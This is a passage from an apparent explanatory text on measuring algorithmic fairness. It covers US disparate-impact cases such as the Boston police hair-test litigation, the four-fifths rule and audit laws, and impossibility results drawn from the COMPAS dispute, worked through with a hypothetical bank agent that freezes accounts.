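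Three months later, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* showed that the size of a hiring disparity can depend heavily on the labour market used for comparison. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. If the labour market included the city, 15.4% of its teachers were Black, and the district's shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If it excluded the city, 5.7% were Black, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which market to use.

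Both cases compared one set of people with a known population. To compare two groups of applicants, statisticians use a related formula:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are the groups' sizes, and p is the rate for everyone together. The result, z, is the gap between the two groups' rates in standard deviations. According to the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), most federal courts have settled on 1.96 as the threshold. If both groups had the same chance, luck would produce a gap at least that large 5% of the time.

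Unlike the impact ratio, z grows with the amount of data even when the hiring rates stay the same. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, for an impact ratio of 0.67. The first firm has ten applicants of each sex, and its z is 0.5. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, there would have been adverse impact against men under the four-fifths rule. The second firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and its z is 1.6, still below the threshold. With 1,000 of each, z would be 5.2.

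The formula also gives the same answer, apart from the sign, whether one counts the people hired or the people rejected, because the gap between the rates and p(1 − p) are the same size either way. The impact ratio depends on which outcome one counts, and this determined who initially won a case about a drug test in Boston.

### The Boston hair test

From 1999 to 2006 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' and cadets' hair every year for cocaine and other drugs. Anyone who tested positive could ask for a second hair test, and a doctor checked whether medical treatment explained the result. If neither check cleared them, the department fired them unless they agreed to drug rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days.

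Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them fired officers, denied using cocaine and sued under Title VII. Their experts said that airborne cocaine powder can settle on the hair of people who have never used it, that it binds more readily to hair with more melanin, and that cosmetic treatments more common among Black people can make the problem worse. The department's experts replied that no scientific evidence showed racial bias in hair testing, and that urine and blood tests show similar racial differences in positive results.

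The officers were therefore alleging unequal false positive rates. Nobody could calculate those rates, because nobody knew who had really used cocaine. The courts had only the test results, which the First Circuit's opinion gives year by year. Added up, they look like this:

| 1999–2006 | Black officers and cadets | White officers and cadets | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 4,222 | 10,835 | |
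| Positive results | 55 | 30 | |
| Share who failed | 1.30% | 0.28% | 4.7 |
| Share who passed | 98.70% | 99.72% | 0.99 |

In 2012 the trial judge, George O'Toole, ruled for the department. He applied the four-fifths rule to the pass rates, found that the Black rate was at least 97% of the white rate, and wrote that "the question is not even close". According to Califano and Kappelman (2012), two lawyers who summarised the ruling for employers, he disregarded the failure rates because the EEOC had written its rule about "selection" rates and not "exclusion" rates. The lawyers advised employers that looking at the same data from a different perspective may produce a better result.

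If the judge had compared failure rates, he would have found that the white rate was 21% of the Black rate, far below four-fifths. His choice follows the wording of the guidelines, but that wording fits hiring, where being selected is the uncommon event that changes someone's life. In a drug test, almost everyone passes, and the uncommon, life-changing event is failing.

The appeals court reversed the decision in 2014. If race had made no difference, about 24 of the 85 positive results would have come from Black officers and cadets, but 55 did. The formula above gives a gap of 7.5 standard deviations, and the department's own experts calculated 7.14.

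Only three of the eight individual years passed the 1.96 threshold. In 2006, five of 522 Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with two of 1,289 white ones. The Black rate was six times the white rate, a larger ratio than for the whole period, but the court's table puts the difference at 1.95 standard deviations. The department objected to combining the years, arguing that the results were not independent because many of the same people had taken the test every year. The court found that the department had not developed this argument in time. The same objection applies to running one test case through an AI model several times and counting each run as new evidence.

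The department also wanted to leave out officers who had accepted rehabilitation or resigned, arguing that the test had identified them correctly. The court refused because the first step was to determine whom the test singled out. Whether the test was right about them was part of the business necessity question.

### Ninety officers out of 500

The First Circuit explained its rejection of the four-fifths rule with a hypothetical police department of about 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. Under a new policy, the department dismisses 90 Black officers and no white ones. If "selection" means keeping one's job, the selection rate is 82% for Black officers and 100% for white officers. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the policy passes the four-fifths rule.

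Counting dismissals instead would flag this policy, but it would also flag far too many others. If the department dismissed a single Black officer and no white ones, the white rate of zero would be less than four-fifths of the Black rate. In another example from the court, the department gives a raise to 12 of its white officers (1%) and three of its Black officers (0.6%). The raise fails the rule, though it affects far fewer people than the dismissals and hurts them less. The rule also gives the same result whether an employer fires one Black employee out of nine or 100 out of 900, although the larger figures are much better evidence of a lasting problem.

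The example of the 90 officers illustrates a general limit of the four-fifths rule. If a practice harms at most 20% of each group, every group's pass rate is between 80% and 100%, so the ratio of any two groups' pass rates, lower to higher, can't fall below 0.80. A benchmark that applied the rule to correct decisions would therefore pass any system whose error rate was 20% or less in every group, even if all the errors fell on one group. At the bank, group A's rate of wrongful freezes is exactly 20%, so the agent would pass even if it never wrongly froze an account in group B.

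### Must a gap be large as well as real?

The department also argued that a gap should have to be practically significant, meaning large enough to matter, as well as unlikely to be chance. The court accepted that tiny gaps can be statistically significant. If a coin lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips, the result is statistically significant, though it amounts to one extra tail per thousand. The court also considered an employer that promotes 9.9% of its white employees and 9.1% of its Black employees. By the formula, that gap reaches 1.96 standard deviations once each group has about 10,300 members.

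The court listed several considerations in the department's favour. The EEOC's guidelines treat practical significance as relevant. A gap that nobody can see without detailed statistics is unlikely to hide an intention to discriminate. And an employer that replaces a practice to remove a very small gap can't be confident that the new one will do better.

Stenger's *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (2015) criticised the decision and argued for practical significance. Raghavan and Kim warn that a large enough set of real data will reveal small, idiosyncratic biases that may not deserve a lawsuit, so a statistically significant result can reflect the size of the sample as much as any discrimination. They cite an article by Jacobs, Murphy and Silva subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". Raghavan and Kim think courts should weigh the size of a disparity together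 with its statistical significance, as many already do.

The First Circuit nevertheless refused to require practical significance, mainly because it could find no principled way to measure it. Statisticians have no accepted cutoff, so judges would have to rely on intuition and employers couldn't predict the outcome. Size alone is also the wrong measure, because the same increase matters more when the harm is worse. A slightly higher rate of mild side effects may not make a drug unacceptable, but the same increase in deaths could. Labelling police officers as drug users and firing them is a grave harm, so even a small disparity in how often it happens could matter.

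The court also thought that other parts of the law already screen out most claims over small gaps. Proving that a small gap is not due to chance takes a large sample, which claimants often lack. An employer with a good reason for its practice can still win, and a claimant who proposes an alternative will struggle to prove that it would shrink a gap that is already small. The court saw little point in keeping a practice that had no good reason behind it just because it harmed few people.

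These arguments suit a lawsuit better than a benchmark. In court, a statistically significant gap only requires the employer to justify its practice. A benchmark designer can generate ten thousand test cases in an afternoon, enough to make a gap statistically significant even if no customer would notice it. Systems that fail a benchmark are also usually labeled as failing without any review of whether the practice behind the gap is necessary or has alternatives. A designer who sets no minimum gap size would have to add that review.

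### Accurate for whom?

After another trial judge had also ruled for the department, the First Circuit agreed in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) that the hair test was job related and consistent with business necessity. The officers accepted that a police force needs to know who uses drugs, so the dispute was about the test's reliability. The court looked at all the results together. No one had questioned the negative results, which made up over 99% of results for white people and over 98% for Black people, so the test was right about nearly everyone even if some or all of the positive results were wrong.

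The Massachusetts Civil Service Commission, an employment tribunal, looked only at the positive results. In 2013 it overturned most of the dismissals it reviewed, because a positive hair test alone did not show that an officer had more likely than not taken cocaine. The First Circuit saw no contradiction, since the commission had to decide whether there was just cause to fire a particular person, while a court applying Title VII decides whether the test serves the employer's needs.

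In benchmark terms, the federal court looked at overall accuracy and the commission looked at precision. When a system rarely intervenes, its overall accuracy depends very little on whether it is right about the people it acts against. If all 55 positive results for Black officers and cadets had been false, the test would still have been right 98.7% of the time for that group, but its precision would have been zero. A benchmark for an agent that can freeze accounts or report people to the police therefore needs to measure precision for each group as well as accuracy.

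The officers had more success arguing that the department had an alternative. They proposed keeping the hair test for everyone, following each positive result with a series of random urine tests, and disciplining only officers who failed one of those. A urine test detects cocaine for only about two days, compared with up to ninety for hair, so the department would have had to repeat it. But the department already did this with officers who returned from rehabilitation, and it would need to retest fewer than 2% of its staff. The court held that a jury could find this alternative equally effective. The court did not require new statistics showing that the gap would shrink, because if the officers' evidence was right, the urine tests would clear innocent Black officers whom the hair test had wrongly flagged.

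Only people the department disciplined after it heard of the alternative in 2003 could win on this ground. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jones v. City of Boston* records a six-day trial in 2018 and a settlement in October 2023, so the case ended without a final ruling on liability. The department had dropped the hair test in 2021, and the city paid $2.6 million to three officers and a cadet, according to the Associated Press' *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias* (2023).

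### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must tell candidates about the tool and publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but the law sets no minimum ratio. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

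The city adopted the ratio from the federal guidelines but not the 0.80 threshold, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.30 meets the audit requirement by publishing that figure. A rejected candidate could then use the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

Few employers seem to have published anything. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.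 An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published ratios are probably better than is typical.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law sets no fixed numerical threshold. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a "particular disadvantage" and the employer can't justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Judges decide case by case what counts as a disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, which began under an older test for sex discrimination, women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, an impact ratio of 0.89 that would pass the four-fifths rule. The European Court of Justice doubted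 in 1999 that this gap was large enough, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted. In 2000, a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that the gap had lasted long enough to need justifying, but accepted the government's justification. Courts can therefore consider how long a gap has lasted, which a single ratio doesn't measure, but employers can't know in advance which gaps they will have to justify.

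### From rule of thumb to software default

Computer scientists were building the four-fifths rule into their tools while courts were playing it down. Watkins and Chen trace this to a definition that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015, under which a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if the ratio of favourable outcomes is 0.8 or lower. The guidelines had treated such a ratio as evidence that would generally interest an enforcement agency. The new definition made the ratio the whole test, with no exceptions for small numbers and no chance for the employer to justify the practice. It also compared the minority with the majority group, whereas the guidelines use the most successful group, which is not always the majority.

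Developers of fairness software then spread the 80% threshold well beyond hiring. The documentation for *Aequitas*, the audit toolkit of Saleiro and colleagues, cites the 80% rule to justify treating any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including ratios of false positive rates. Audit-AI, a package from the hiring company pymetrics, described the rule as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggests no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for one there, found none, and took 80% from IBM's toolkit. By February 2022, developers had downloaded the open-source packages more than 600,000 times.

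Developers who run one of these tools may still discover a gap they would have missed. Raghavan and Kim worry mainly about passing becoming the goal. Hiring-software companies often test a model, remove the data that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. They can do this without learning why the gap arose. A company can also choose a cutoff score that two groups reach at similar rates, even if the scores above it strongly favour one group. The gap then returns when a recruiter works down the list from the top.

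## Why can a system not equalise every error rate at once?

The four-fifths rule compares outcomes. If a benchmark compares errors instead, a system that equalises one error rate across two groups may be unable to equalise another. Researchers worked out why after a public dispute in 2016 about a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) examined the tool's record in Broward County, Florida, which used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them with later criminal records, and counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new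 crime within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

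Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally predictive. A higher-risk score was right about 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals would see the scores very differently.

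*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had assembled their two-year dataset incorrectly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it did not settle the dispute.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that Northpointe's finding and ProPublica's were connected. If precision is the same in two groups with different base rates, the false positive rates or the false negative rates must differ.

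The bank example shows why. Group A has 500 stolen accounts, and the agent freezes 80% of them, or 400. Its precision is 0.80, so it makes one wrongful freeze for every four justified ones, which comes to 100. Group A has 500 sound accounts, so the false positive rate is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20. The same steps work for any group and give a general formula:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

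The first factor is the number of stolen accounts per sound account, the second is the number of wrongful freezes per justified freeze, and the third is the share of thefts that the agent catches. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.05 for group B. The second and third factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold gap in the rate of wrongful freezes comes entirely from the first factor.

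A group with more thefts will have more justified freezes. If freezes are equally reliable in both groups, it will also have more wrongful ones. Those wrongful freezes are spread over a smaller number of honest customers, because more of the group's accounts are stolen.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. The first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If precision and the false negative rate had each been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Slightly better precision for Black defendants lowered the ratio, but COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, which raised it by more.

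A calibrated score with one cutoff for everybody typically produces more false positives and fewer false negatives in the group with the higher base rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, where this happens wherever the common cutoff lies. A separate cutoff for each group can equalise the error rates, but precision then differs between the groups, and a US employer is not allowed to use different cutoffs by race or sex.

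A gap in error rates that follows from arithmetic can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a court gives everyone with a high-risk score a longer sentence. If the extra time were a year, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 extra months if they were Black and 2.8 if they were white.

### Moving the gap at the bank

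The bank can choose which rates to equalise. The table compares its original agent with three other versions.

| | Original agent | More wrongful freezes in B | Fewer freezes in A | Fewer wrongful freezes in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| False negative rate, A and B | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
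| Precision, A and B | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.94 and 0.80 |

Suppose the bank equalises the error rates by making the agent less careful with group B. The agent now freezes 160 of the 800 sound accounts there, along with the same 160 stolen ones as before. Precision, the share of freezes that are correct, falls to 0.50 in group B, compared with 0.80 in group A. Another 120 honest customers lose access to their money, and nobody in group A is better off.

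The bank could instead keep precision at 0.80 in both groups and randomly cancel three in four of the agent's freezes in group A. That would leave 100 justified and 25 wrongful freezes in group A, and the false positive rate would be 0.05 in both groups. But the agent would miss 400 of the 500 thefts in group A.

The last version needs a better agent that still catches 400 thefts in group A but wrongly freezes only 25 accounts there instead of 100. The error rates are equal, but precision is 0.94 in group A and 0.80 in group B. This agent does at least as well as the original for every group on every rate in the table, yet a benchmark that required equal precision would fail it and pass the original.

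### Risk scores and the two exceptions

Many systems produce a probability and leave the decision to someone else. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for these systems, using three conditions. First, scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the accounts with a score of 0.3 are stolen in both group A and group B. Second, stolen accounts should have the same average score in both groups. Third, the average score of sound accounts should also be the same in both groups.

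Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can meet all three conditions only when the groups have equal base rates or when prediction is perfect, so that every stolen account can get a score of 1 and every sound account a score of 0.

The proof needs little more than addition. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of stolen accounts in it. Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score of its sound accounts and y the average score of its stolen ones. Then

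(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

This gives x = 1 − y for group A and x = (1 − y) ÷ 4 for group B. If x and y must be the same in both groups, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and many solutions exist.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee that a system will meet them, or that its scores will be useful if it does. For example, a system that gave every account the same score, equal to the common base rate, would meet all three.

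The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as algorithms. It also holds when a system uses group membership or randomises. It assumes that the true outcomes are given and the base rates are fixed.

### Equal outcomes conflict with equal errors

The two exceptions don't make every combination of fairness measures possible. A perfect agent would freeze only the stolen accounts, 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.625, the same as the original agent's and below the four-fifths threshold.

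An agent's overall freeze rate in a group is

false positive rate + base rate × (share of thefts caught − false positive rate)

If the error rates are equal but the base rates differ, the freeze rates can match only when the term in the last brackets is zero, which means the agent freezes stolen and sound accounts equally often and is useless for detecting theft. Smola and Smola (2026) prove this result for scores in general in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If an agent freezes 80% of stolen accounts and 20% of sound ones in both groups, the freeze rates differ by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percentage points.

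An employer could still justify such a disparity in court, but a benchmark that failed systems on the impact ratio alone would fail a system that made no errors.

### A fixed total to divide

Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that some gap has to exist. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the gaps must be in total. Their equation for outcomes with two values, such as stolen or sound, is

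imbalance between groups + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × difference in group make-up

Imbalance is the difference in scores between members of the two groups who had the same true outcome. Miscalibration is the difference in true outcomes between members who had the same score. The equation weights both by how many people are affected and how much the groups overlap. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the true outcome, counted as 1 or 0. At the bank, the difference in group make-up is group A's share of the stolen accounts (500 of 700) minus its share of the sound ones (500 of 1,300), or 0.33.

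Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for yes-or-no decisions. It assigns every frozen account a score of 0.80, the share of frozen accounts that were stolen, and every open account a score of 0.11, the equivalent share for open accounts. The original agent then has a mean squared error of 0.118, and the total is 0.118 × 0.33, or 0.039. The gap in wrongful freezes contributes 0.016 of this. The other 0.023 comes from the accounts left open, since 20% of them are stolen in group A and 5% in group B.

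Making the agent less careful with group B removes the gap in error rates but raises the total to 0.050, all of it in precision and in the accounts left open. Reducing wrongful freezes in group A lowers the total to 0.030. Elzayn and Goldin conclude more generally that a change that keeps accuracy the same can only redistribute unfairness, and one that lowers accuracy adds to it.

Their experiments on the COMPAS data fit this. Models trained on more features predicted better and had lower total unfairness. Standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total.

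The identity assumes two groups and a score calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. It also adds gaps with their signs, so gaps in opposite directions offset each other. The version of the bank's agent that cancels freezes in group A has a total of 0.062, which is 0.085 in one direction minus 0.023 in the other. A designer who cares about the largest gap, or about all gaps regardless of direction, can't rely on the total alone.

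The conflict can also disappear when outcomes have more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which the outcome is any number between 0 and 1, and the model's only information is whether it is above one half. Group membership depends only on that same fact. The model predicts 0.25 or 0.75 and is often wrong about the exact number, but it is still both calibrated and balanced between groups with different average outcomes. The conflict may therefore be weaker for a benchmark that grades the size of a loss, and not just whether a theft occurred.

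### The Pokémon theorem

A designer cannot certify that a system is fair by checking that it satisfies many criteria. Smola and Smola prove that, as long as the two groups' data differ, a system can satisfy every criterion on any finite list and still violate another.

They represent the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If the arrow is at right angles to every direction on the checklist, every criterion equals zero even though the arrow has length. For example, the bank's agent could have equal error rates overall, on weekdays and for new customers, and still make more mistakes for group A on late-night transfers.

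Unlike the earlier results, this one holds even when base rates are equal. It assumes two groups and a broad definition of a criterion, under which almost any function of the data whose average differs between the groups counts as a violation. Some violations will be differences that nobody would call unfair, such as one group having longer email addresses. If a designer can decide in advance that only differences in combinations of a fixed number of features matter, a finite checklist is enough.

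The remaining difference can also be small. Smola and Smola calculated which criteria would detect the most difference and measured how much was left after a system satisfied them. On the COMPAS data, satisfying two criteria made the remainder too small to measure. The theorem is a good reason not to call a system fair just because it passed a benchmark, but it doesn't suggest that a well-chosen short list of criteria misses much.

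### Are small gaps good enough?

The impossibility results assume that rates must be exactly equal, which no benchmark needs. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision may each differ a little between groups. It counts the possible combinations of these rates on a grid. There were 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, almost all of no practical interest because the base rates had to match, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points.

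They then looked at five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine, student performance in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and US census data. For each outcome and each way of grouping people, they searched for a selection of people that would nearly equalise all three measures. In 29 of 32 cases, they found one for at least one number of people selected. A tolerance of five points was usually enough when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes when they differed by twenty.

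Base rates near 50% made a suitable selection easier to find. For commute times in New York, base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, and a suitable selection existed at any size from 5% to 55% of the people. For a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, no suitable selection existed.

These findings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the search used the true outcomes. It showed that a suitable set of people existed, but not whether a model could find them from the information available beforehand. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing this in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of trained models and reduced violations of three conflicting criteria together, with little loss of performance.

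Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a system can nearly meet their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues' results are consistent with this proof and show that "nearly" can cover many practical cases.

At the bank, base rates differ by 30 points, so only a much better agent could meet a tolerance of five points. If it still caught 80% of thefts in each group, a precision of 0.91 in group A and 0.86 in group B would give false positive rates of 7.9% and 3.3%. The gaps in detection rate, precision and false positive rate would then all be within five points. But the ratio of the false positive rates would still be 2.4, so a benchmark that used the 0.8 to 1.25 range from *Aequitas* would fail the agent.

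*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) questions a different assumption, that base rates are fixed. If people respond to fines or rewards, an institution could equalise the error rates and then set different penalties for the two groups so that they break the rules equally often. Precision would then be equal too, but two people with the same decision against them could face different penalties because of their group. This would hardly help at the bank, because the base rate there depends on thieves and not on the customers whose accounts the agent freezes.

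### Why matched sets change the problem

All these conflicts between error rates and precision arise only when base rates differ between groups, and in a matched set they are the same. If a designer writes 200 account histories, 100 with a theft and 100 without, and tests each under a group A name and a group B name, the base rate is 50% in both groups. Equal error rates then mean equal precision, by Chouldechova's formula, and equal freeze rates.

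The designer can therefore demand equality on all of these measures at once, and a developer can't defend a gap by pointing to base rates. The designer can also require the agent to make the same decision on both copies of each account, which equal rates don't ensure. If an agent froze five sound accounts only under the group A name and five others only under the group B name, its false positive rates would be equal even though the name had decided ten cases. Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, testing for this requires running each copy several times.

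Resampling ordinary records until the base rates match cannot replace a matched set, because the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who used data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Equalising the base rates made classifiers look unbiased by the usual measures, but a disparity of ten percentage points remained once the researchers corrected for bias in the recorded outcomes. In some conditions the measured discrimination changed direction. A matched set avoids this problem only if its designer knows the correct answers independently of past decisions.

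### How the conflict returns in deployment

Suppose an agent passes the matched set by catching 80% of thefts and wrongly freezing 5% of sound accounts, whichever name it sees. Its precision in the test is 0.94 for both groups. If it keeps those error rates at the bank, where half of group A's suspicious accounts and a fifth of group B's are stolen, its precision will still be 0.94 for group A but only 0.80 for group B. This agent is the version in the earlier table with fewer wrongful freezes in group A. If the bank used it on a population in which only 1% of accounts were stolen, its precision would fall to 0.14.

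Precision in a test therefore depends on how many thefts the designer included. Error rates carry over better to real use, but only if the legitimate and stolen accounts in the test resemble those the agent will meet. They may not if, for example, one group travels more and the agent treats foreign logins as suspicious.

Equal outcome rates can also conflict with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that the two are compatible when base rates are equal, but that the conflict returns when the records a model later handles are unbalanced. The reported disparity can even depend on which population an auditor chooses. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) kept the records and predictions in a census dataset the same, and found that changing only the weight of each part of the population changed the reported disparity.

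The designer of a benchmark built from realistic cases therefore has to decide which rates should match, based on which differences are unfair and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the benchmark requires equal false positive and false negative rates, it should allow precision to differ, and publish each group's precision and base rate so that users can see the consequence. If it requires more than one measure to match within a tolerance, the designer should first check that a useful system could pass. Bell and colleagues offer a free tool that checks this using the base rates and the tolerance.

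A designer can also use Chouldechova's formula to test a developer's claim that base rates explain a gap in wrongful freezes. The developer should be able to show that the formula predicts a gap of that size when precision and the false negative rate are equal across groups. For the bank's original agent, it predicts the whole fourfold gap. For COMPAS, it predicts a ratio of 1.63, compared with an observed ratio of 1.91. The test depends on the recorded base rates being accurate, though, and COMPAS's base rates count arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

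Even when the formula predicts the whole gap, it does so for a given precision and false negative rate, and a better agent could improve both. The bank's agent wrongly freezes 100 accounts in group A, but it is mathematically possible for another agent to wrongly freeze only 25.

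## Which differences between groups are unfair at all?

A better agent might narrow the bank's gap in wrongful freezes, but people disagree about whether the gap is unfair. Some philosophers and lawyers think honest customers in both groups should face a similar risk of a freeze. Others think a gap in error rates is at most a sign of unfairness elsewhere, and that a system can have such a gap without treating anyone unfairly.

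### People, coins and rooms

The best-known argument that error gaps are not unfair in themselves comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden lists eleven proposed criteria of fairness, including calibration, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision. He then describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and checks which criteria it meets, since a criterion can't be necessary for fairness if a fair predictor violates it.

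In his example, each person receives a coin at random. Some coins favour heads and others tails, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people go at random into room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor ignores the rooms. It uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well.

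Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (0.30) | 4 of 10 (0.40) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (0.10) | 4 of 10 (0.40) |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (0.75) | 6 of 10 (0.60) |
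| Mistakes of both kinds | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. It violates ten of the eleven criteria and meets only calibration within groups. Three-quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the other scores are accurate in the same way. The base rates are equal, so the violations have a different cause from the conflicts in the impossibility theorems.

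Hedden concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten criteria, and he argues briefly for calibration. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of theft in one group and a 60% chance in another, anyone using the score would have to read it differently depending on the customer's group. Hedden thinks that would mean treating people differently because of their group. He doesn't claim that every calibrated system is fair, since one might still use race or a stand-in for it.

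He also accepts that an error gap can be evidence of unfairness, and that races, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and affect people's lives. His argument needs only one example of a fair predictor with unequal error rates, even an unrealistic one. But the example is little guide to how often real gaps arise without unfairness. With twenty people in each room, the easy coins can end up in one room by chance, but with thousands in each, this would almost never happen. A large gap in a large test therefore has some cause connected with the groups, even if the system treats everybody alike.

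Hedden's conclusion applies directly to predictions and only indirectly to decisions based on them. The bank's agent predicts theft and decides whether to freeze the account. Even if its prediction is fair, freezing the account may not be.

### How risk is spread within a group

The coin example depends on what statisticians call infra-marginality. Cases near a system's cutoff are marginal, and the rest are infra-marginal. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) describes the problem as the sensitivity of error rates to people and predictions far from the cutoff. A system can apply the same standard to everyone and still have unequal error rates if one group has more clear cases than the other.

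The bank's original agent could be doing this if it gives every account a calibrated risk score and freezes those that score at least 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts frozen | 500, all scoring 0.80 | 200, all scoring 0.80 |
| Stolen accounts among them | 400 | 160 |
| Accounts left open | 500, all scoring 0.20 | 800, all scoring 0.05 |
| Stolen accounts among them | 100 | 40 |

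These are the totals from the original table, so the false positive rates are still 0.20 and 0.05. But the agent used one cutoff for everyone, and every account it froze had an 80% chance of being stolen.

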